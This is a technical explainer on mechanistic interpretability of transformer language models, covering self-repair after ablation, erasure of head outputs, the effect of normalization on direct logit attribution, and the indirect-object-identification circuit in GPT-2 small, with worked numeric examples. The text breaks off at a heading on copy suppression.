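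A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head two layers from the end, the neuron that repaired the most made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases. They observed that the few strongest neurons together often account for most of the layer's repair, but they gave no summary statistic because slight changes to the set-up could alter it.

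There are two reasons not to treat these neurons as a fixed group that performs the repair. First, the top neurons were selected for having the largest positive changes, and other neurons change in the opposite direction. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed a little, with effects that partly cancelled, so the top neurons' contributions can add up to more than the whole repair. Second, the top neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

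### How the final normalization repairs a logit

Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair remained when they froze the outputs of all later components and let only the final normalization respond. They had expected nearly all self-repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers. The previous sections treated the scale ρ as a constant, but here it can change, so S is the scale in the original run and S′ is the scale after the ablation.

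Suppose that no later attention or MLP layer responds. Let z be the final residual stream, Δh the change in the head's output, and u the readout direction for the correct token. Then:

Old logit = u·z/S

New logit = u·(z + Δh)/S′ = (S/S′) × (u·z/S) + (S/S′) × (u·Δh/S)

The term u·z/S is the old logit, and u·Δh/S is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives the formula:

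Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Both changes in this formula are new minus old, so a loss is negative. Suppose the old logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5, and the scale shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. If we instead subtract the altered value from the original, the direct effect is 0.5, the total effect is 0.21, and the self-repair is 0.29.

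A 2% change in scale thus offsets more than half of the head's contribution, because it amplifies what every other component wrote. If S/S′ were about 1.034, the two terms would cancel and the ablation would appear to have no effect. With a larger ratio, removing a helpful head would raise the logit. The formula also works for the toy model, where removing the late head changed the scale from 3 to 2.52, a ratio of 1.19. The result is 0.19 × 3 − 1.19 × 2 = −1.81, which matches the loss calculated earlier.

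The scale usually shrinks because a head with a high direct effect tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its output makes the stream shorter, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again on the top 2% of tokens. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of the tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

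This kind of repair depends strongly on the output metric. Rescaling multiplies all logit differences by the same factor, so it can make the model more or less confident but cannot change which token ranks first. If the researcher in the example had measured a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 15, the same rescaling would have restored only 0.06 of the lost 0.5, leaving a total effect of 0.45.

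To estimate how much the normalization contributes to self-repair, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to the normalization. They expressed this remainder as a share of the head's direct effect on each token, limited each share to between 0 and 100%, and averaged the shares. The average was around 30% in many layers.

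They warn that this number shows the effect exists but is not a precise estimate. Some shares are so extreme that the average means little without the cap. But a capped average of 30% could come from a moderate repair on every token, or from the normalization restoring more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens.

Their paper calculates the 30% as a share of the direct effect, but its introduction and discussion present it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is 50% of the self-repair.

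### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

Another way to study the normalization is to remove it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the variable scale in each LayerNorm with a constant, which makes the normalization linear. Replacing all the scales at once destroys the model's performance, so they replaced them one by one and trained the model briefly after each replacement.

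The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered version of The Pile, their cross-entropy loss (the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's.

Baroni and colleagues then tested how accurate DLA is in GPT-2 Small. They compared each attention head's DLA score with a measure of its direct effect, obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the final LayerNorm's scale. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average absolute difference was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30 to 66%. The difference was 58% in a control model with similar training that kept its LayerNorm, and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

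These percentages measure only the error from freezing the scale. Both calculations hold the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers fixed, so the comparison does not include erasure or backup. The 0% follows from the model's construction, because the two calculations are identical when the scale is constant. In a model without LayerNorm, a high DLA score can still be a poor guide to the effect of ablation, because later layers can change their outputs in response.

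The formula from Rushing and Nanda helps explain why the error can be so large. When rearranged, it shows that the DLA score exceeds the recomputed direct effect by (S/S′ − 1) times the part of the logit that the head did not write. In the worked example, this is 0.02 × 14.5 = 0.29. The error grows with the other components' contribution to the logit, so it can exceed the whole score of a head that writes little. An average error of 49% across all heads therefore does not mean that the score of a head with a strong direct effect is wrong by half.

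Removing LayerNorm did not measurably improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches at once. Researchers had suspected that normalization caused much of the method's error. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the kind in which Mary and John go to a shop, patching the residual stream before each block. The average improvement across layers was −0.026 on a normalized logit-difference scale, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts.

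### Neurons that act through the scale

Because of the normalization, a component can also affect the output even when its DLA score for every token is near zero. In the toy model, the final stream is (5, 1, 1), and the unembedding vectors for Paris and Rome are (2, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Suppose a neuron in the last MLP layer writes (1, 2, −4). Its dot product with each unembedding vector is zero, so its DLA score is zero for both cities.

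The neuron's output still makes the stream longer. It becomes (6, 3, −3), and its scale rises from 3 to 4.24. The logits fall from 4 and 1 to 2.83 and 0.71, which reduces the difference from 3 to 2.12. The neuron has made the model less confident without favouring either answer, and Paris is now about 8 times as probable as Rome instead of 20 times.

Researchers call such neurons entropy neurons or confidence neurons, since entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that these neurons write mostly in directions to which the unembedding matrix barely responds, so they have little direct effect on any logit, but a considerable effect through LayerNorm. The study found them in GPT-2 Small and in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

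Models without LayerNorm provide a test of this explanation, because a neuron cannot act through a scale that never changes. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. Replacing any one of them with its average value increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The effect was also weaker in the control model, which was trained further but kept LayerNorm, so the additional training accounts for part of the drop.

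The model without LayerNorm was overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but this must be a misprint, since the confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the confidence neurons explains only part of the increase.

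Confidence neurons are an exception to the close match between direct and total effects in the last MLP layer, and a ranking by DLA score would miss them. A researcher could find them by ablating neurons while letting the normalization scale change, or by looking for neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on any token.

### Later measurements and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again to name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. They zeroed the outputs of heads that copy the answer from the prompt, choosing the number of heads in each model so that all six lost a similar direct contribution, about 0.8 points of the logit difference between the two names. They then measured how much the difference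 actually fell on 2,000 new prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Pythia model | Direct effect of the removed heads | Total effect | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, later computation more than made up for the heads' lost contribution, so the heads would have looked slightly harmful in an ablation study. In the two largest models, about two thirds of the lost contribution was still missing at the output.

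Part of the difference comes from heads that lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. In the 410M model, these copy-suppression heads reduced the logit difference by about 1.1 in the unaltered run, and by less when the answer-copying heads were removed. In the 12B model, they reduced it by only 0.2 in the unaltered run, so removing the answer-copying heads could reverse less suppression.

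Later heads can be active even when their net response is small. In the 12B model, the changes in all the other attention heads added up to only 0.07 points of support. But when Gupta and colleagues held the heads that responded most helpfully at their original outputs, the total effect rose from 0.58 to 0.88. They suggest that larger models may spread the response over more heads, some of which cancel each other out, but they did not test this.

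They also found compensation without deleting anything. In Pythia-410M, they stored the weights of ten answer-copying heads at 4-bit precision, with a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Self-repair can therefore occur without the unnatural input that a deleted head leaves behind.

These results are not enough to conclude that larger models repair less in general, because the table covers one narrow task and one model family, and zero ablation disturbs the normalization scale more than other methods do. How much a model repairs can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head on the same task grew steadily during fine-tuning until an abrupt change.

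Gupta and colleagues also studied GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and the OPT family. All of these models were released in 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no confirmed replication of self-repair on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the percentages in this section may not apply to current models.

### Explanations for self-repair

A model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so the ability to cope with such a loss looks like a waste of parameters. One early explanation was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary, because they found the same ability in a Chinchilla model trained without it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would reward redundancy, but they offer no evidence.

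Rushing and Nanda favour a different account, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers make small corrections to a running prediction of the next token, and several heads can do the same job. Normally, an early head does the job, and its output signals to later heads that the job is done. If the early head is missing, a later one does the job instead.

As evidence, Rushing and Nanda multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the head's own input. The head then wrote less toward the correct token, which suggests that it contributes less when its output is already present. But other heads wrote more, and Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads do not seem to be repaired. They also stress that the normalization's share of the repair looks like a side effect of the arithmetic.

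In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the later components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one. A deletion gives only one data point, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on when a signal disappears from a component that always responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

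Ahmad and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, classify factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually changed each of these neurons from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse. At each step, they measured how much other neurons and single output directions supported the verdict.

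Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably to the change, and 52 of those 68 moved against the core neurons. The responses were close to linear, whereas a backup that switched on only after the signal had gone would have stayed flat and then risen. Lines fitted to three settings explained 65 to 91% of the variation at held-out settings, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that, on this task, much of the apparent compensation is opposition that already exists in the unaltered run. It is weaker evidence that this explains all self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of judgement at one token position. They also selected the directions based on output weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

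Ahmad and colleagues also found that the normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This figure is not directly comparable to the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, who divided by the direct effect of the ablated head. Ahmad and colleagues instead measured changes in the total effects of later components, on a different task and with an intervention that does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

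## Experiments on components whose output is later erased

Erasure occurs when a later component writes part of the negative of what it reads. It happens during the model's normal forward pass, without a researcher removing anything. The late MLP layers that suppress the top token behave in roughly this way. Janiak and colleagues identified both a head that writes and the heads that erase its output, then computed DLA for each.

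Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components might erase information that later layers don't need, a role they called memory management. Their reason was that a transformer has many more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce.

Janiak and colleagues looked for this in GELU-4L, a small language model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers with eight attention heads each, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so L0H2 is head 2 in the first layer.

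### The projection ratio

To measure how much of one vector is present in another, Janiak and colleagues define the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a·b / |b|²

Here b is the output of the component under study, and a is either the residual stream at some point or the output of another component. A ratio of 1 means a extends as far in the direction of b as b itself does. A ratio of 0 means a is at right angles to b, and a negative ratio means a points against b.

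In the toy transformer, the early head writes (3, 0, 1), whose squared length is 10. The MLP layer then writes (−1, 1, 0), which has a dot product of −3 with the head's output, so its ratio is −3/10, or −0.3. If the MLP layer had written (−3, 0, −1) instead, the ratio would be −1 and it would have completely erased the head's output.

The stream's projection ratio is the sum of the ratios for everything in it. After the toy model's MLP layer, the embedding contributes 0.3, the early head 1 and the MLP layer −0.3, for a total of 1. The early head's output looks untouched because the embedding happens to point partly the same way and offsets what the MLP layer removed. A projection ratio measures how much the stream contains along a direction, regardless of which components put it there, so it can't establish erasure without an intervention.

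### Six heads that remove the output of one

Janiak and colleagues ran GELU-4L on 300 random samples of its training data and projected the residual stream onto the output of every component. The result was clearest for head L0H2. The median ratio of the projection to the head's output was close to 0 before the head wrote its output and close to 1 afterwards. It stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2.

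Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios. The median ratio for their combined output was −0.907, so they typically removed 90.7% of what L0H2 had written. The amount varied a good deal. At a quarter of the measured positions, the ratio was −1.128 or lower, so the six heads removed more than L0H2 had written and left the stream pointing slightly the other way. Janiak and colleagues think most of this variation comes from the position in the text, not from the prompt.

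The six heads might have written the same vectors regardless of L0H2's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the value input of the heads in layer 2, which each head uses to compute the vectors it copies. They left the attention weights and the rest of the model's inputs unchanged. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91 and brought the median ratio of each erasing head close to zero. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on L0H2's output reaching the heads through the value input. The ratio also fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components contribute to the erasure.

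This is strong evidence that the six heads respond to L0H2 and remove its output. The evidence that this removal serves to manage memory is much weaker. Janiak and colleagues did not identify the components that use L0H2's output before it disappears, and they left open whether later components write anything new into the cleared space. They are also unsure what L0H2 does, although they note that it resembles a head that carries information about a token's position.

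### The DLA scores of the writer and the erasers

If some heads write the negative of L0H2's output, their DLA scores should have the opposite sign to L0H2's. Janiak and colleagues tested this on 30 samples from the training data. They took the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position, which gave roughly 30,000 data points.

The six heads' total score was only weakly correlated with L0H2's score (−0.159). Janiak and colleagues suggest that the heads also do many unrelated things that affect their scores. They therefore isolated the part of the heads' output that depends on L0H2 by taking the heads' normal output and subtracting their output when they can't read L0H2. The DLA score of this part had a correlation of −0.702 with L0H2's score and a best-fit slope of −0.613, whereas perfect erasure would make both −1.

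When L0H2 appears to add 1 point to a logit difference, the erasing heads remove about 0.61 points on average. This 61% is less than the 90.7% from the projection ratio because the two numbers refer to different directions. Suppose a head writes (1, 1) and later heads write (−0.6, −1.2). The projection ratio is −0.9, but the later heads remove 60% of the first head's score along the readout direction (1, 0) and 120% along (0, 1). We therefore can't infer from the projection ratio how much of a head's contribution to a particular logit later heads erase.

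The slope can't serve as a correction factor for single prompts either, because a correlation of −0.702 means the line explains about half of the variance (0.702² = 0.49). The remaining 0.39 points are also not L0H2's total effect. The calculation leaves out the responses of components in layers 0 and 1 and of the parts of later heads that compute attention weights, all of which can read L0H2's output.

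### Four prompts with misleading scores

Janiak and colleagues then built examples in which DLA would mislead a researcher. They searched for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output and chose four. For each token, they wrote a prompt that makes it a natural continuation and checked that the model ranks it first.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
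|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class named MyClass, then "def" on an indented line | __ | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a considerable DLA score for the model's top prediction on all four prompts. A researcher who saw only the cupboard prompt might conclude that the head predicts the opposite of "top" as the next word.

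To test such a reading, Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with its input on unrelated text of the same length, using 300 random samples. The score hardly changed, so L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" even when the text is unrelated to cupboards. The same test greatly changed the scores of the four other heads that scored highest on these prompts. Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions, despite its scores.

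### What replacing the input can detect

The replacement test shows that L0H2's score doesn't depend on the prompt, but not that later heads erase the output. At a given scale, the score is the same whether or not layer 2 removes the output.

Four imaginary heads illustrate the difference. Each scores 1 for "bottom" over "top" on the cupboard prompt. Two write the same vector on every prompt, and the other two write a vector that is specific to the prompt and averages to zero over unrelated text. If a head's output is later erased, it is erased completely.

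| Head's output | Later layers | DLA score | Score with unrelated input | Score minus the mean | Points left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Keep it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | Erase it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt-specific | Keep it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt-specific | Erase it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the input gives the same result for both constant heads, so it can't distinguish the one whose output later layers erase. It also fails to identify the prompt-specific head whose output is erased, because that head's score changes with the prompt just as a useful head's would, although none of its contribution reaches the logits. This head is a counterexample to Janiak and colleagues' expectation that a score that is mainly an artifact of erasure will stay the same when the input changes.

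L0H2 most closely resembles the constant head whose output disappears. Janiak and colleagues' evidence for the erasure is the projection ratios and the blocked value input, both measured on random training text. They don't report how much the erasing heads remove on the four prompts.

Subtracting a mean baseline would have removed the misleading scores without any need to consider erasure. If L0H2 scores about the same on 300 unrelated texts as on the cupboard prompt, subtracting its average score on those texts leaves almost nothing. The average should come from the same position in each text, since the head may carry positional information, and this is easy with texts of equal length. The four prompts mainly illustrate the baseline problem, because a head with constant output could produce the same high scores in a model with no erasure.

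L0H2 contributes directly to the four predictions when its output is compared with zero, but contributes almost nothing when its output is compared with its average. Janiak and colleagues seem to have the second comparison in mind when they argue that a head is very unlikely to improve these predictions without using the tokens in the prompt.

They studied one head in one small model and call for further research on other components and larger models. They chose the four tokens because L0H2's output aligns with them, so the examples show that this error can occur, but not how often.

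They advise testing many prompts, especially ones with different correct answers, and using activation patching alongside DLA. These two checks catch different errors. If "bottom" is correct on half of the prompts and "top" on the other half, the constant heads score 1 on one half and −1 on the other, so they average zero. A prompt-specific head that promotes the correct word each time still averages 1, even if later heads erase everything it writes. Activation patching can catch that case because it lets the later heads' outputs change in response.

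### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026; earlier version presented at NeurIPS 2025), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found a related pattern in much larger models. They treat each layer as a unit, adding up everything its attention heads and MLP write at a token. They then compare the outputs of different layers by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

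In five of the seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point against the output of the layer just before it, measured on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText. Similarities between neighbouring layers' outputs were usually between −0.3 and −0.15, with some as low as −0.4, and the pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. Outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show the pattern.

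A similarity of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Real layer outputs cluster in fewer dimensions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers on different tokens, where the standard deviation was 0.033. They count a pair of layers as opposed if their similarity is −0.1 or below, about three standard deviations from the average even under this stricter comparison.

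Still, the amount removed is small compared with the nine tenths that the six heads removed in GELU-4L. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, their cosine similarity equals the projection ratio, so a value of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote.

The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. It also varies between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other at newlines, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability".

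Most of the opposition seems to come from MLP layers, whose outputs point against those of the preceding attention and MLP layers. The outputs of different attention layers tend to point the same way. In GELU-4L, by contrast, attention heads erased L0H2's output two layers later.

GPT-2 models may therefore still have erasure, even though the pattern is absent in GPT-2. GELU-4L itself follows the GPT-2 design, and comparing whole neighbouring layers could easily miss a single head whose output is erased two layers later.

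### Does the opposition depend on the earlier layer?

Two adjacent layers could write opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier in the residual stream. To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues added α times the first layer's output to the second layer's input. They varied α from −1, which removes the first layer's contribution, to 1, which doubles it.

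The more of a the second layer received, the more strongly its output opposed a, and the relationship was close to linear. The same held in every layer with the pattern, although Patrawala and colleagues plot only five randomly chosen tokens for each. This supports a direct dependence of the second layer's output on a, but it doesn't show how much of a the layer removes, because cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors.

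When they removed the first layer completely, the similarity became positive in some layers, most strongly in the early ones. The second layer then wrote part of what the first would have written. This would count as self-repair in an ablation study, even though the second layer opposes the first in the unaltered run. The result fits the argument from Ahmad and colleagues that apparent compensation can come from components that were already responding in the opposite direction. Patrawala and colleagues are more cautious, noting that such extreme changes create inputs the model never receives in normal use and that a separate repair mechanism might be responsible.

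They also looked at which parts of its input the second layer counteracts. They used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the layer's approximate response to any small change in its input. From it they derived a set of directions, each with a number for the fraction of a change along that direction that the layer adds or removes. At −1 the layer cancels the change completely, at 0 it leaves the change alone, and at 0.5 it increases the change by half.

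Patrawala and colleagues selected the 50 directions in which a was largest and repeated this for 50 opposing pairs of layers. The numbers clustered around −1 and 0.5 for these pairs, but only around 0 for 50 pairs that did not oppose each other. The second layer therefore cancels some of the strongest directions in its neighbour's output and reinforces others, rather than shrinking the output evenly. However, the 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance of a.

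Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer proposes several candidate features and the next layer rejects those that don't fit the context. For example, at the end of the number 1,808,202, a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They say they did not test this hypothesis. It differs from memory management, in which components remove information after it has been used, and an output erased one layer later has had little time to be used.

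### What this implies for DLA scores

DLA depends on a single direction, while Patrawala and colleagues measure opposition across the whole residual stream, so the two can disagree. With the toy model's readout direction (2, −1, 0) and scale of 3, a layer that writes (1, 0, 3) has a DLA score of 0.67. If the next layer writes (0, 0, −2), the cosine similarity between the two outputs is −0.95, but the second layer's score is 0 and the first layer's contribution is unchanged. If the next layer writes (−1, 0, 1), the similarity is 0.45, but the second layer's score is −0.67, which exactly cancels the first layer's score.

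Any consequence for DLA therefore has to be inferred. A DLA score overstates what survives of the first layer's contribution if the next layer cancels output along the readout direction, and understates it if the next layer reinforces that output. The measurements don't show which case is more common, but they are a reason to be careful with scores from the first two thirds of a model such as Llama 3, where the opposition is strongest.

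Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured cancellation at the logits in 18 models, 12 of them trained by other people, by splitting the predicted token's logit into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. Large positive and negative scores therefore routinely offset each other, although the sums alone can't show that one component responds to another. The factor of seven also depends on how finely the model is divided, because treating each head as a single component would hide any cancellation within it.

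Oskin also added vectors to the stream at different depths of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 design and measured how much of their direction remained at the end. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. The model's own outputs may behave differently from these artificial additions, but the results fit what happened to L0H2 and suggest that a high DLA score needs more checking when it belongs to a component in the first layers.

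## Circuits traced back from the output by interventions

A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers can start at the logits, identify the components that write the answer, then look for the components that influence those, and so on. Direct effects help only with the first step. Researchers worked backward this way in two early case studies, on GPT-2 small in 2022 and Chinchilla 70B in 2023. In both models, some components were much more or much less important than their direct effects suggested.

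### The task and the control prompts

Wang and colleagues call the task of naming the recipient indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary. A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The recipient's name comes first in some prompts and second in others, so always copying the first name would not work.

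Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the recipient's name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject's name, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The recipient's name had an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference doesn't reflect this because it compares only the two names.

For control prompts, the researchers reused the three-name sentences from their mean ablations, such as "After Alice and Tom went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to". No name appears twice in these sentences, so none is the obvious answer.

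### Path patching step by step

Path patching measures how much one head affects a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or an input to a later head. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and save the outputs of all heads.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the head its output from the control prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Let the MLP layers and normalization respond, and save what arrives at the receiver.
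4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved value, and let everything after the receiver respond.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it, so the drop in the logit difference is the head's direct effect as Wang and colleagues define it. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

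This direct effect differs from a DLA score because path patching includes paths through later MLP layers, recomputes the final normalization's scale, and uses the head's output on the control prompt as the baseline instead of zero. It could therefore rank two heads differently from DLA even if neither affected any other head.

### The heads that write the answer

Only a few heads in the last layers had large direct effects. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9) lowered the logit difference considerably, so these heads support the answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 oppose the answer, since replacing their outputs raised the difference.

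These results don't explain why a head favours Mary. Wang and colleagues found that the three supporting heads gave the recipient's name an average attention weight of 0.59. They then calculated the dot product of each head's output with each name's unembedding vector, which is a DLA score for that name without the division by the normalization scale. On 500 prompts, the correlation between this score and the head's attention to the name was more than 0.81. This suggests that the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

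Wang and colleagues separately tested this explanation using each head's weights, with a measure called the copy score. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, after the first MLP layer, calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that position, and applied the unembedding to the result. For each of the three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers.

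The two opposing heads also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their output reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers named them negative name movers.

### Heads that act through other heads

The name movers would give the wrong answer if they attended to "John", so Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs their attention. A head's attention depends on a query, computed at the position where the head writes, and on keys, computed at the positions it can read from. The researchers repeated path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. When they replaced what these heads contributed to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for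 the subject of the sentence.

These heads write at the last position, so they have DLA scores, but the scores leave out this effect on attention. The heads signal which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by inserting head outputs taken from specially constructed prompts. Reversing the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while replacing the name signal with that of a random name lowered it to 2.45. Both signals matter, but position matters more. Neither signal has to point toward Mary's unembedding vector to help the model answer "Mary".

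The S-inhibition heads read these signals mainly from the position of the second "John", where two kinds of head write them in parallel. Duplicate-token heads, such as 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, such as 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token after the first "John", where previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 have recorded the preceding token.

To check that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with ones that carried a different position. The drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept the position, the drop was less than 8% as large.

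The complete circuit has 26 heads. Nine of them act at earlier token positions, so their direct effect on the next token is exactly zero, and no DLA threshold could find them. Wang and colleagues also removed whole classes of heads from the isolated circuit, with all heads outside it held at their average output on control prompts:

| Heads removed | Where they write | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
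| 2 previous-token heads | After the first "John" | 1.31 |
| 3 duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | 0.60 |
| 4 induction heads | Second "John" | 0.97 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | Last position | 0.24 |
| 3 name movers | Last position | 2.11 |
| 2 negative name movers | Last position | 4.07 |

The intact circuit's logit difference is 2.62 in the appendix that contains these results, but the figures in the main text imply 3.10. With either value, the name movers have the largest positive direct effects, but removing them reduces the logit difference less than removing any other class of heads that supports the answer. Removing the S-inhibition heads eliminates nearly all of the model's preference for Mary.

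The circuit also yields a prediction that can be tested without intervention. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the recipient's name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

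A list of heads still doesn't fully explain how the model does the task. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP layer did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 points.

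### What happens when the name movers are missing

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2 points. They repeated the path patching in the altered model and found that other heads had taken over. They selected the eight strongest that did not belong to another class, using an admittedly arbitrary cutoff of 2%, and called them backup name movers.

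The eight heads grouped under this name behave in different ways. Four resemble ordinary name movers even in the unaltered model. Two attend to both names about equally and copy both. Head 11.2 prefers to copy the subject's name, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

The two negative name movers also suppressed the answer less once the name movers were removed, and head 10.7 even promoted it slightly. The 5% is therefore a net figure that combines the loss of the three name movers, larger contributions from the backup heads and less suppression from the negative heads.

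The loss was larger when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the isolated circuit. That left 2.11 points, which is 19% below the starting value in the appendix and 32% below the one implied by the main text. A likely reason is that heads outside the circuit can respond in the full model, but not in the isolated circuit, where the researchers hold them at their average outputs.

### Copy suppression

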